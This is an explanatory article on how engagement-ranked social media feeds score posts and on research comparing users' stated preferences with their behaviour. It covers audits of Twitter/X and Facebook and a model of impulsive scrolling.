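# Stated preferences, user surveys and sensitive content in engagement-ranked feeds

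## How do engagement-ranked feeds work, and where could users' answers enter?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts a person sees when they open Facebook, Instagram, X (formerly Twitter) or a similar service. The older design, the reverse-chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts the person follows, newest first. Most large platforms now run engagement-ranked feeds, which order posts mainly by how much engagement each one will probably get from that user. Engagement means any action on a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching.

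Engagement ranking treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, which economists call revealed preference. But people also click on things they would rather not have seen. A common proposal is therefore to ask users what they want, through surveys, settings or buttons, and to use their answers, known as stated preferences, to change the order of posts. Advocates tend to hope that this will make people more satisfied with their feeds and also reduce hateful, sexual or hostile material, but either could happen without the other. For example, someone who says in a survey that they enjoy posts insulting a rival political party would get a more satisfying feed that was no less hostile.

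### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it builds the Facebook feed in four steps. The system first gathers recent posts from the user's friends, Groups and Pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged as breaking its rules. It then collects thousands of data points about the posts, their authors and the user, such as how often the user comments on videos. More than 100 models use these data to predict things such as how likely the user is to comment on a given post. The system then combines the predictions into one relevance score per post and sorts the posts by score. Near the end of this process, it adds recommended posts from strangers, and then advertisements.

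X has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow its process more closely. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through the code X released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post.

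The value model is the formula that combines such estimates into a score. Its core is usually a weighted sum, and X (2026) gives its own version in the documentation of its code:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the number of points the company assigns to that action. Models estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, and people at the company choose the weights. On X, likes, replies and reposts have positive weights. Blocking or muting the author and reporting the post have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke a block loses points.

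Some actions can count far more than others. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, as Bekavac and Mayer recount, a reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author then responded to it in some way. X left the working weights out of its 2025 release and published them on 13 August 2026. Copying a link to a post then counted as much as 40 likes, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. The weights change often. Around the start of December 2026, a like was worth 0.708 points and "not interested" minus 55.72, down from minus 43.2 in August, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's reading of the latest code. At those values, a one per cent chance that the user will press "not interested" cancels a 79 per cent chance of a like.

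The ranking system then adjusts the summed score. In the 2025 code, the default settings multiplied the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and that of a reply by 0.75 again. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score does not double its audience, because the effect depends on the user, the post and how readers respond.

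### A worked example

Suppose a platform gives a post 1 point for a click, 2 for a like and 10 for a comment, and subtracts 20 for "not interested". Three posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed: a headline promising a shocking dental secret, a post mocking the voters of a party this user opposes, and a friend's photograph of a new puppy. The table gives the predicted probability of each response to each post, with the weights at the head of each column.

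| Post | Click (×1) | Like (×2) | Comment (×10) | "Not interested" (×−20) | Engagement score | "Worth my time" (×0.5) | Score with survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental headline | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Mocking post | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Puppy photograph | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The headline's sum is 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.44, and it ranks first because of its clicks. The mocking post ranks second, largely because of its comments, and the puppy ranks last. If the platform adds a term for the probability that this user would answer yes to the question "Was this post worth your time?", with a weight of 0.5, the headline drops to the bottom and the puppy rises to the top.

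The mocking post stays in second place. If the predicted chance of a yes had been above 0.64, the post would have moved to first, and if it had been below 0.36, the post would have fallen to last. So the survey term pushes a hostile post down only if users say they value it less than the alternatives. The result also depends on the weight. At 0.1 instead of 0.5, the scores would have been 0.46, 0.41 and 0.40, and the posts would have stayed in their original order.

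### What kinds of signal there are

A term in the sum needs a value for each post, which limits where different kinds of answer can go. The usual vocabulary comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of an eight-hour workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, which the group discussed and refined, looking for consensus. The paper lists public evidence under most of its propositions, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Many other statements take the form "one platform reported" and rest on company data that outsiders cannot check. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues say at the start that they see much unrealised potential in signals other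 than engagement. Their reports of disappointing results deserve somewhat more trust because they go against that view.

In their scheme, a post's quality score is a number that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good end and bad end, such as the likelihood that the post is spam or contains nudity. The score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their labels, or a simple rule, and it can be included directly in the sum.

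An item-level survey asks about one post, for instance whether it was worth the user's time. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users and posts. The sample is small, but it avoids a bias in likes and comments, most of which come from a small fraction of users. Because users are never asked about almost all of the posts in their feeds, the company trains a survey prediction model to estimate what they would have said. The estimate is then added to the sum like any other prediction, as in the example above and on Facebook.

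A user control is a setting or button that changes what the user will see later. Few people use most of these controls, which can act at several points in the process. Muting a keyword on X removes posts before scoring. Pressing "Show more" on Facebook temporarily raises the score of that post and others like it. X also predicts whether a user would press "not interested" on a post, and gives that prediction a large negative weight. None of the 15 predictions in X's documentation is of a survey answer, but the "not interested" prediction already brings a form of stated preference into the ranking, even for people who never press the button.

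A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience or attitudes, such as how satisfied they are with the service or whether they encountered bullying on it in the past week. The answer isn't about a particular post, so it can't be a term in the value model the way an item-level answer can. But it can influence the ranking indirectly. A company can test a new version of the formula on some users and compare their answers with everyone else's to decide whether to keep the new version.

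Retention, or whether users keep coming back, also describes a person over time and not a post. Companies measure it by daily active users or number of sessions. It is easy to confuse with engagement, partly because "the platform maximises engagement" can refer to several levels of decision. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in the ranking formula, the results that decide whether a feature launches after a test of a week or two, the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months, and the figures by which the whole company judges itself. A formula can consist mostly of clicks and comments while the company's leaders care mainly about retention. Cunningham describes the industry this way in his own essay, *Ranking by Engagement*, where he says leaders would generally give up significant amounts of engagement for a small gain in retention.

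Nobody has a settled method for finding the weights that would produce the most retention. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Ordinary usage data are more plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot differ from other users in ways analysts can't fully correct for. Workshop participants broadly agreed that effort and intent matter, so a long comment or a bookmark is a better sign of future use than a quick tap. In one public example, YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks alone to maximising clicks and watch time together. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose.

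### Sensitive, low-quality and rule-breaking content

Complaints about "bad content" in feeds group together three kinds of content that surveys would affect differently. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and scams, draws engagement and then disappoints the user. The dental headline is an example. Sensitive content is material that the platform regards as a liability, whether or not its rules forbid it, such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan attacks. The post mocking the other party's voters is an example. Rule-breaking content is whatever the platform's written rules prohibit, such as a threat to kill a named person. The categories overlap, since a racial slur may be both sensitive and against the rules, and many platforms ban scams.

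Platforms try to keep rule-breaking posts out of the feed altogether, so users' answers have little role in handling them. Meta drops flagged posts from the inventory before ranking starts, and X filters out spam, violence and gore after scoring. Much sensitive material still passes through these filters. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) studied what they call "margin content", which includes insults and targeted cursing that violate no rule and so stay on the platform. Heavy Twitter users saw more of it, both in total and as a share of what they viewed.

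An engagement model can fail to distinguish low-quality posts from sensitive ones, because people click on both. Cunningham separates them by their later effects, with low-quality content driving users away and sensitive content typically keeping them. The evidence for the first effect is fairly good. For a random group of users, Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking, chiefly those against clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month the group was more active, with about 0.4 per cent more post views, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and grown.

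There is less evidence on sensitive content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites, saw fewer advertisements and shifted some of their use to other social media. This fits Cunningham's account. However, toxicity is only one part of sensitive content, and six weeks may be too short to show the long-term effect, since the results of Facebook's clickbait experiment were misleading after a month.

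### Why platforms rank by engagement

Companies rank feeds partly because there are so many posts. Before Instagram introduced its ranked feed in 2016, people missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections, according to *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked at Instagram. That explains why a company would put some posts ahead of others, but not why it would order them by predicted engagement. The stronger reason is that people use engagement-ranked feeds more, and several experiments have measured by how much.

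Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in or before 2018. Time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and coauthors, 2023) reports a much larger experiment during the 2020 US election. It covered 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs. Some users got reverse-chronological feeds and the rest kept the default. Over three months, average time spent in the chronological group fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

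Twitter ran the longest comparison. When it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a group of users on a chronological one, and years later that group was still seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts per day. Time spent and posts viewed measure use, which is not quite the same as retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that multiple platforms found substantially lower retention among users with chronological feeds, with effects that lasted for months or years, but those results are unpublished.

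An experiment run without company involvement found a less one-sided result. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. When these users moved to the ranked feed, a combined measure of their engagement, based on survey answers, rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Moving users from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered it by 0.06, which could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Both changes are in the same direction as the companies' results, but self-reported use over seven weeks is a coarser measure than a platform's own logs.

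None of this shows the effect of ranking by engagement alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in the companies' experiments were the full production versions, which ranked posts using many terms besides predicted engagement. The chronological feeds usually weren't purely chronological either, since they had some quality filters and rules to keep the feed varied.

In the 2020 experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70 per cent higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its ranked one, and 20 per cent higher on Instagram. The chronological feeds on both platforms also showed more political content, but Facebook's had fewer posts with uncivil language or slurs. On Twitter, the share of views that went to marginally abusive posts was about 8 per cent higher in the chronological group. Ranking by engagement may explain why the ranked feeds had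 less unreliable news and, on Twitter, less abuse, but the quality terms inside those feeds could equally explain it. The experiments cannot separate the two.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Marginal abuse had a slightly lower prevalence, or share of all post views, in Twitter's ranked feed than in its chronological one. But Bandy and Lazovich found that users of the ranked feed saw more of it in total because they viewed many more posts. Multiplying average prevalence by average post views, both relative to the ranked group (1.08 × 0.62), suggests that the chronological group saw roughly a third less marginal abuse. These experiments also changed only what viewers saw, so people writing posts still had reason to write for the ranked feed that most of their readers used.

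## How far apart are what people say they want and what feeds show them?

People use engagement-ranked feeds more than chronological ones, but usage figures don't show whether they wanted the posts they saw, so researchers have to ask them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected posts in February 2023 from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They asked each person which of those posts they wanted to see.

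### How the Twitter audit worked

The researchers recruited participants from CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to do research tasks. Participants had to be adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each person installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while the page was hidden from them. At the same moment, the researchers requested the ten newest posts from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements and private posts.

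The person then took a half-hour survey, which showed the posts from both feeds mixed in random order. About two of the ten posts were usually in both feeds, and the survey showed those only once. People could take part once in each of four rounds, so the 806 participants completed 1,730 surveys.

For every post, readers rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much of each emotion they themselves felt. They also said whether the post was about a political or social issue. If it was, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether the author was expressing anger, frustration or hostility towards the opposing side. They also said whether the post made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

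Milli and colleagues report most of their results in standard deviations (SD), which let readers compare questions with different answer scales. For anger, they averaged each person's ratings over the posts in that person's chronological feed. The SD measures how far a typical person's average is from the overall average, so an effect of 0.5 SD means that the ranked feed moved the average by half that distance. If people's averages differ little, a small change in ratings can be a large effect in SDs, so the raw figures are useful too.

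### What the ranked feed showed

The largest effect was on anger, which was 0.47 SD higher in posts from the ranked feed. Readers detected at least slight anger in 26 per cent of ranked posts and 18 per cent of chronological ones. Partisanship, meaning a post's distance from the political centre, was 0.24 SD higher in the ranked feed, as was hostility towards the opposing side, which appeared in 11.6 per cent of ranked posts and 8.5 per cent of chronological ones.

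Compared with the chronological posts, the ranked posts also made readers angrier (0.27 SD) and made them feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD), but left them slightly happier (0.12 SD). The ranked feed didn't contain noticeably more politics, but 62 per cent of its political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Because readers can misjudge a post's tone, the researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label about 25,000 of the posts from their text alone, and the results were similar.

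The answers about what people wanted are less one-sided. Users wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted its political posts less, by 0.18 SD. Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and one SD is about 0.36 points on this scale. The overall gain therefore equals about one answer in 43 moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and the loss on political posts equals about one in 15 moving from "yes" to "indifferent".

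| Answer | All posts, chronological | All posts, ranked | Political posts, chronological | Political posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 63% | 65% | 60% | 56% |
| Indifferent | 24% | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| No | 13% | 13% | 16% | 22% |

Because both feeds had about the same amount of politics, the ranked feed must have done better on non-political posts. People wanted nearly two thirds of the posts in the ranked feed and rejected about one in eight. Even among the political posts, they wanted more than half.

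The stated preferences were nearly tied, but Twitter found a large difference in use in its own long-running test. Both findings can be true, because a user could like each post only a little more and still scroll for much longer. Together, they suggest that the extra use is a poor measure of how much more people value what they see.

Engagement ranking may not explain all of the difference between the two feeds. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, wrote 1,387 of the ranked posts in the data, roughly 8 per cent, compared with 151 of the chronological ones. The technology newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. Bekavac and Mayer found that code Twitter released in 2023 also multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else.

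The chronological feed has its own bias towards accounts that post often. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feed and 14 times in the ranked feed. News agencies tend to write in a restrained style, which may partly explain why the chronological feed was calmer.

### A feed ranked by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed for each person. They ranked the roughly 20 posts the person had rated, with "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", broke ties at random, and kept the top ten. They also built a variant that subtracted half a point from any post readers had labelled as hostile to the opposing side. They had planned the comparison of the two original feeds in advance, but not these two analyses. The table gives the average for each feed.

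| Measure | Chronological | Twitter's ranked feed | Ranked by answers | Ranked by answers, with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wants posts like it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Anger expressed by author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
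| Posts hostile to the opposing side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

Ranking posts by people's answers gave them far more of what they said they wanted. Part of this gain is automatic, because the researchers measured success with the same answers they had used to choose the posts. A real platform would have to predict most of the answers and would get some wrong. The increase in happiness is better evidence because it comes from a separate question. However, people answered that question about the same posts in the same sitting.

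Anger, partisanship and hostility were all lower in the new feed than in Twitter's ranked feed, but slightly higher than in the chronological one. Much of the fall didn't depend on users' answers. Half of the posts available for the new feed came from the calmer chronological feed, so about 10 per cent of posts picked at random would have been hostile. On this rough estimate, random picking would have produced about two thirds of the drop in hostility from 11.6 to 9.3 per cent, and users' answers the other third. The split is about the same for anger and partisanship. By contrast, random picking would have made readers slightly less happy than Twitter's ranking did.

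Ranking by users' answers also changed whose posts they saw. Under Twitter's ranking, right-leaning posts made up 16 per cent of the political posts left-leaning users saw, compared with 8 per cent in the chronological feed. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning posts was 21 per cent in both. Of the three feeds, the one ranked by answers had the smallest share of posts from the other side and the largest share from the reader's own side. Milli and colleagues found that this change in whose posts people saw explained almost all of the fall in partisanship.

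Ranking by readers' answers also reduced hostility unevenly, because readers rejected attacks on their own side but mostly kept attacks on the other. Posts attacking the reader's opponents made up 34 per cent of political posts in Twitter's ranked feed and 33 per cent in the feed ranked by answers. The mocking post in the earlier worked example likewise kept its place because the reader valued it. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

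The variant that took half a point off hostile posts reduced attacks on the reader's opponents to 17 per cent of political posts. Overall hostility fell well below the level of the chronological feed, and people wanted the posts just as much. The penalty was too small to move a hostile post that got a "yes" below one the reader was indifferent to. It only reordered posts that got the same answer, and there were many of those because readers had only three possible answers.

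A finer scale, such as one to ten, would produce fewer ties, so a penalty large enough to matter would sometimes replace a post with one the reader wanted less. Users might then be worse off, which they were not in this study. The extra reduction in hostility came from the researchers' decision to penalize hostile posts, which ranking by users' answers alone had not done. A platform would have to make the same decision, and would need software to find the hostile posts, since readers labelled them in this study.

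The main weakness of both feeds is that they had few posts to draw on. Twitter chose from a much larger pool, which Milli and colleagues note may have included civil posts from the other side that people would have welcomed. Nobody used the new feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have scrolled less, come back less often or changed their minds about what they wanted.

The data also cover only one moment for each feed and, as in the companies' experiments, people posting still had reason to write for the ranked feed. Over months, users may follow accounts that the ranking showed them, which would let the algorithm influence the chronological feed too. The participants weren't typical of Twitter users. About 77 per cent leaned left and 53 per cent were under 35, which matters most for the results about political sides.

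### Race and religion on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, found signs that ranking a feed by stated preferences would make it less focused on people's own group, at least when the groups are racial or religious. They interviewed 662 American Facebook users by video. Participants shared their screens, and an interviewer recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who posted. The participants rated how much they wanted to see these posts, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely). The interviewers didn't tell them that the study was about race.

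When users wanted two posts equally, the one by a friend of their own race was on average 1.19 places higher in the feed. The researchers repeated the study with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a gap of 1.11 places. The users' ratings showed almost no preference for their own group in either country.

Facebook's ranking followed people's ratings so loosely that a gap of about one place in 60 outweighed a substantial difference in preference. In the American data, posts by same-race friends in the bottom quarter of a user's preferences ranked higher on average than other friends' posts in the next quarter up.

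For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts the person had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 59.9 per cent of those posts, 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts Facebook showed, and 44.7 per cent of the ten the user most wanted to see. Facebook's feed was therefore between what people did and what they said they wanted. Agan and colleagues didn't build a feed from the ratings, but these figures suggest that such a feed would have shown more posts from friends of other races than Facebook's did.

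The researchers attribute the bias to quick, automatic choices, and tested this by asking people to pick films that strangers had supposedly recommended. They randomly gave each stranger a name that signaled race and gender. In the first experiment, with 981 people, participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender was from their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those who saw a fast countdown on the screen. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no reliable preference in either condition.

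The researchers then trained a simple ranking model on each set of choices. In both experiments, the model trained on hurried choices favoured the person's own group more, even though the men in the second experiment had shown no clear bias. The researchers detected no racial bias in whom Facebook's "People You May Know" feature suggested. This fits the same explanation, because people say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

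On Twitter, ranking posts by what people said they wanted had the opposite effect and showed them more posts from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own side both when they react automatically and when they stop to think. The studies also define groups differently, one by politics and the other by race. The side a political post takes is part of its message, so someone can reject the message without rejecting the person, whereas a friend's race usually has nothing to do with what the friend posted.

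People may also find it easier to admit that they don't want to hear from political opponents than from friends of another race. Agan and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. When they asked 50 participants what the study was about, nobody mentioned race, and participants would have had to keep a running tally across 60 posts to hide a bias. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely, but people may still have been generous to all their friends because a stranger was watching. Either way, whether stated preferences widen or narrow what people see seems to depend on which groups are involved.

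### Young adults and the quality of news

Answers and behaviour may differ more on the quality of news sources. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 first completed a survey with two tasks. In one, they had a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half came from low-quality sources, meaning unreliable news sites, conspiracy pages and highly partisan pages. In the other, they divided ten coins among eight new posts from the same kinds of source, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

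The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them any more than with low-quality ones. This result doesn't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and screened out the four who didn't. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap, but the test was easy to meet. A person only had to engage with a kind of low-quality post that they had given one coin or none. Ten coins spread over eight posts average 1.25 each, so someone who divided them almost evenly could qualify with a single tap.

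In the interviews, each participant ranked or discarded 15 posts to design a news feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked posts by total Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a goal, while five mentioned entertainment.

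Their feeds also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference needn't create echo chambers, which is more hopeful than the Twitter result. But the participants were choosing for someone else, from posts the researchers had balanced politically, and people often recommend more variety for others than they would choose for themselves. The Twitter study asked users about their own feeds, so it is a better guide to what a platform would get from asking its users.

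Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, and one of these explained that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which American news sources were reliable. A platform that relied on users' answers about quality would face the same problem, since people can only ask for reliable news if they recognise it.

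The study provides less evidence about hostility, because it measured quality by the reliability of the source, and an accurate post can still be divisive. One participant hesitated over a post that seemed factually correct but likely to stir up ill feeling between the parties.

### X since the Twitter audit

X has changed its ranking system since February 2023, but later audits suggest that the gap has persisted in some form. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users who installed a browser extension in September and October 2024. The researchers asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label which of these values each post expressed. They considered only posts from accounts the users followed,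 so they could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of adding posts by strangers.

For each person, the researchers compared the order of the 19 values by importance to that person with their order by how strongly they appeared in the feed. The correlation between the two orders is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation was 0.30 for the posts available from followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the feed's ranking promoted, it was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

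A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and the question was broader than the one about individual tweets. Someone who ranks caring as their top value may still want to read about crime or elections, so a mismatch in values doesn't prove that users would reject the posts.

The study helps to show which kinds of engagement are closest to what people say. Posts that users liked or reposted tended to match their values, in both parties. Posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that X then shows them more of the same because it gives replies so much weight. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited, because the researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies.

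A second audit used far more data but no real users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, controlled the accounts, playing 14 characters with different ages, backgrounds and political views. It browsed each account's ranked "For You" feed and chronological "Following" feed, and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

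Across more than 200,000 post views, toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts made up a larger share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Left-leaning posts did not get a significant boost overall, and the ranked feed showed right-leaning characters fewer of these posts than the chronological feed did.

This agrees with the Twitter audit on hostile content, but not with Twitter's earlier internal data, in which marginally abusive posts were slightly less common in the ranked feed. The studies measure different things, and X's "For You" feed also includes posts from strangers, so ranking may not explain the whole difference. Morosini and colleagues also could not measure stated preferences, because their accounts had no preferences beyond the researchers' instructions.

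Both audits describe X as it was in autumn 2024. In 2025, X added labels from its own language model, Grok, to the code that filters and ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer found that the released code omits the instructions Grok follows and the definitions of labels such as "low quality". The labels are off by default in that code, and outsiders can't see whether X turns them on in the live feed. Researchers would have to survey users again, about posts in the current feed, to find out how well it matches what users want.

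## Why do answers and behaviour differ, and which should count?

When people say they want one thing and click on another, they may be acting against their own wishes, or the survey may have failed to measure those wishes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically how people act against their own wishes. They compare social media to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing, and the host takes this for enthusiasm and refills it. The platform in their model likewise wants its users to be happy but can only observe how much they consume. Users can therefore end up worse off even if the company isn't putting profit ahead of them.

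### Two selves sharing one feed

The user in the model sees posts one at a time, and two "selves" share control over whether to continue. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering leaving. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for how long the impulsive self is likely to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

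- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time a post takes.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each post that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each post brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Then the user has had enough but keeps scrolling for as long as the posts appeal to the impulsive self. This lasts another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding the phases together gives two formulas:

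session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. On average, the user wants five posts and gains 5 from them, then scrolls through one more and loses 1, so the session lasts six posts and the net benefit is 4. The table compares this feed with four others the platform might try, keeping W at 1.

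| Feed | v | q | p | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Padded out | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Too moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The more moreish feed and the more interesting one both lengthen sessions from six posts to nine, but the first cuts the user's benefit from 4 to 1 while the second raises it to 7. A company that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart. The padded feed has the longest sessions, although it is no more moreish than the original. As an example of padding, Kleinberg and colleagues give a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

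If the platform keeps making the original feed more moreish, sessions grow to ten posts and the net benefit falls to zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user quits. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

Some moreishness can still be good for the user if it comes with posts the user enjoys more. Suppose q stays at 0.8 but v is 1.6 + 0.8p, so that value rises with moreishness. The net benefit is then 3 with no moreishness, 4 when p is 0.5 and 2.2 when p is 0.8. A platform that eliminated all unwanted scrolling would therefore benefit the user less than one that allowed a moderate amount.

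### Junk food, salad and what a survey can reveal

Kleinberg and colleagues call content "junk food" if it is very moreish but has little value, so people consume more of it than is good for them. They call content "salad" if it is valuable and not very moreish. They prove that engagement is a nearly perfect guide to users' benefit when no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. The labels depend only on the user's own considered view, so a post mocking the other party's voters counts as salad for a reader who, on reflection, is glad to have seen it.

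A platform can use surveys to find out whether its content is closer to junk food or salad. It can test changes to the feed and ask users afterwards how satisfied they were with their session. If the changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction, as in the move from the original feed to the moreish one, the content is closer to junk food and the platform should rely less on engagement. If session length and satisfaction rise together, the content is closer to salad. This takes far fewer survey answers than ranking every post by survey.

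A platform could also compare long and short sessions on the same feed, but the results are harder to interpret. On the feed that stays interesting for longer, the model's average benefit is 1 after a one-post session and about 6.5 after a nine-post session. On the more moreish feed, it is 1 however long the session lasts. When p and q are equal, on average half of the extra posts in a session are wanted, so each extra post adds an average of v/2 and subtracts W, which here cancel out. If p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, though it may rise at first. Real sessions also differ in ways the model leaves out. Someone with a free evening may scroll for longer and also be in a better mood, so an experiment that changes the feed is more reliable evidence.

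The model also implies that a platform could test for moreish content without a survey, by interrupting the feed with a reminder to take a break. People who still want more posts will carry on, while people who are only hooked will tend to leave, so many departures right after the reminder would indicate moreish content.

### Other explanations for the gap

The model shows how impulsiveness would affect a feed, but not whether impulsiveness causes the gaps researchers have measured. If impulsiveness does cause them, the gaps should grow when people are rushed and shrink when they have time to think. The film-choosing experiments by Agan and colleagues gave this idea mixed support. Several other explanations lead to different predictions.

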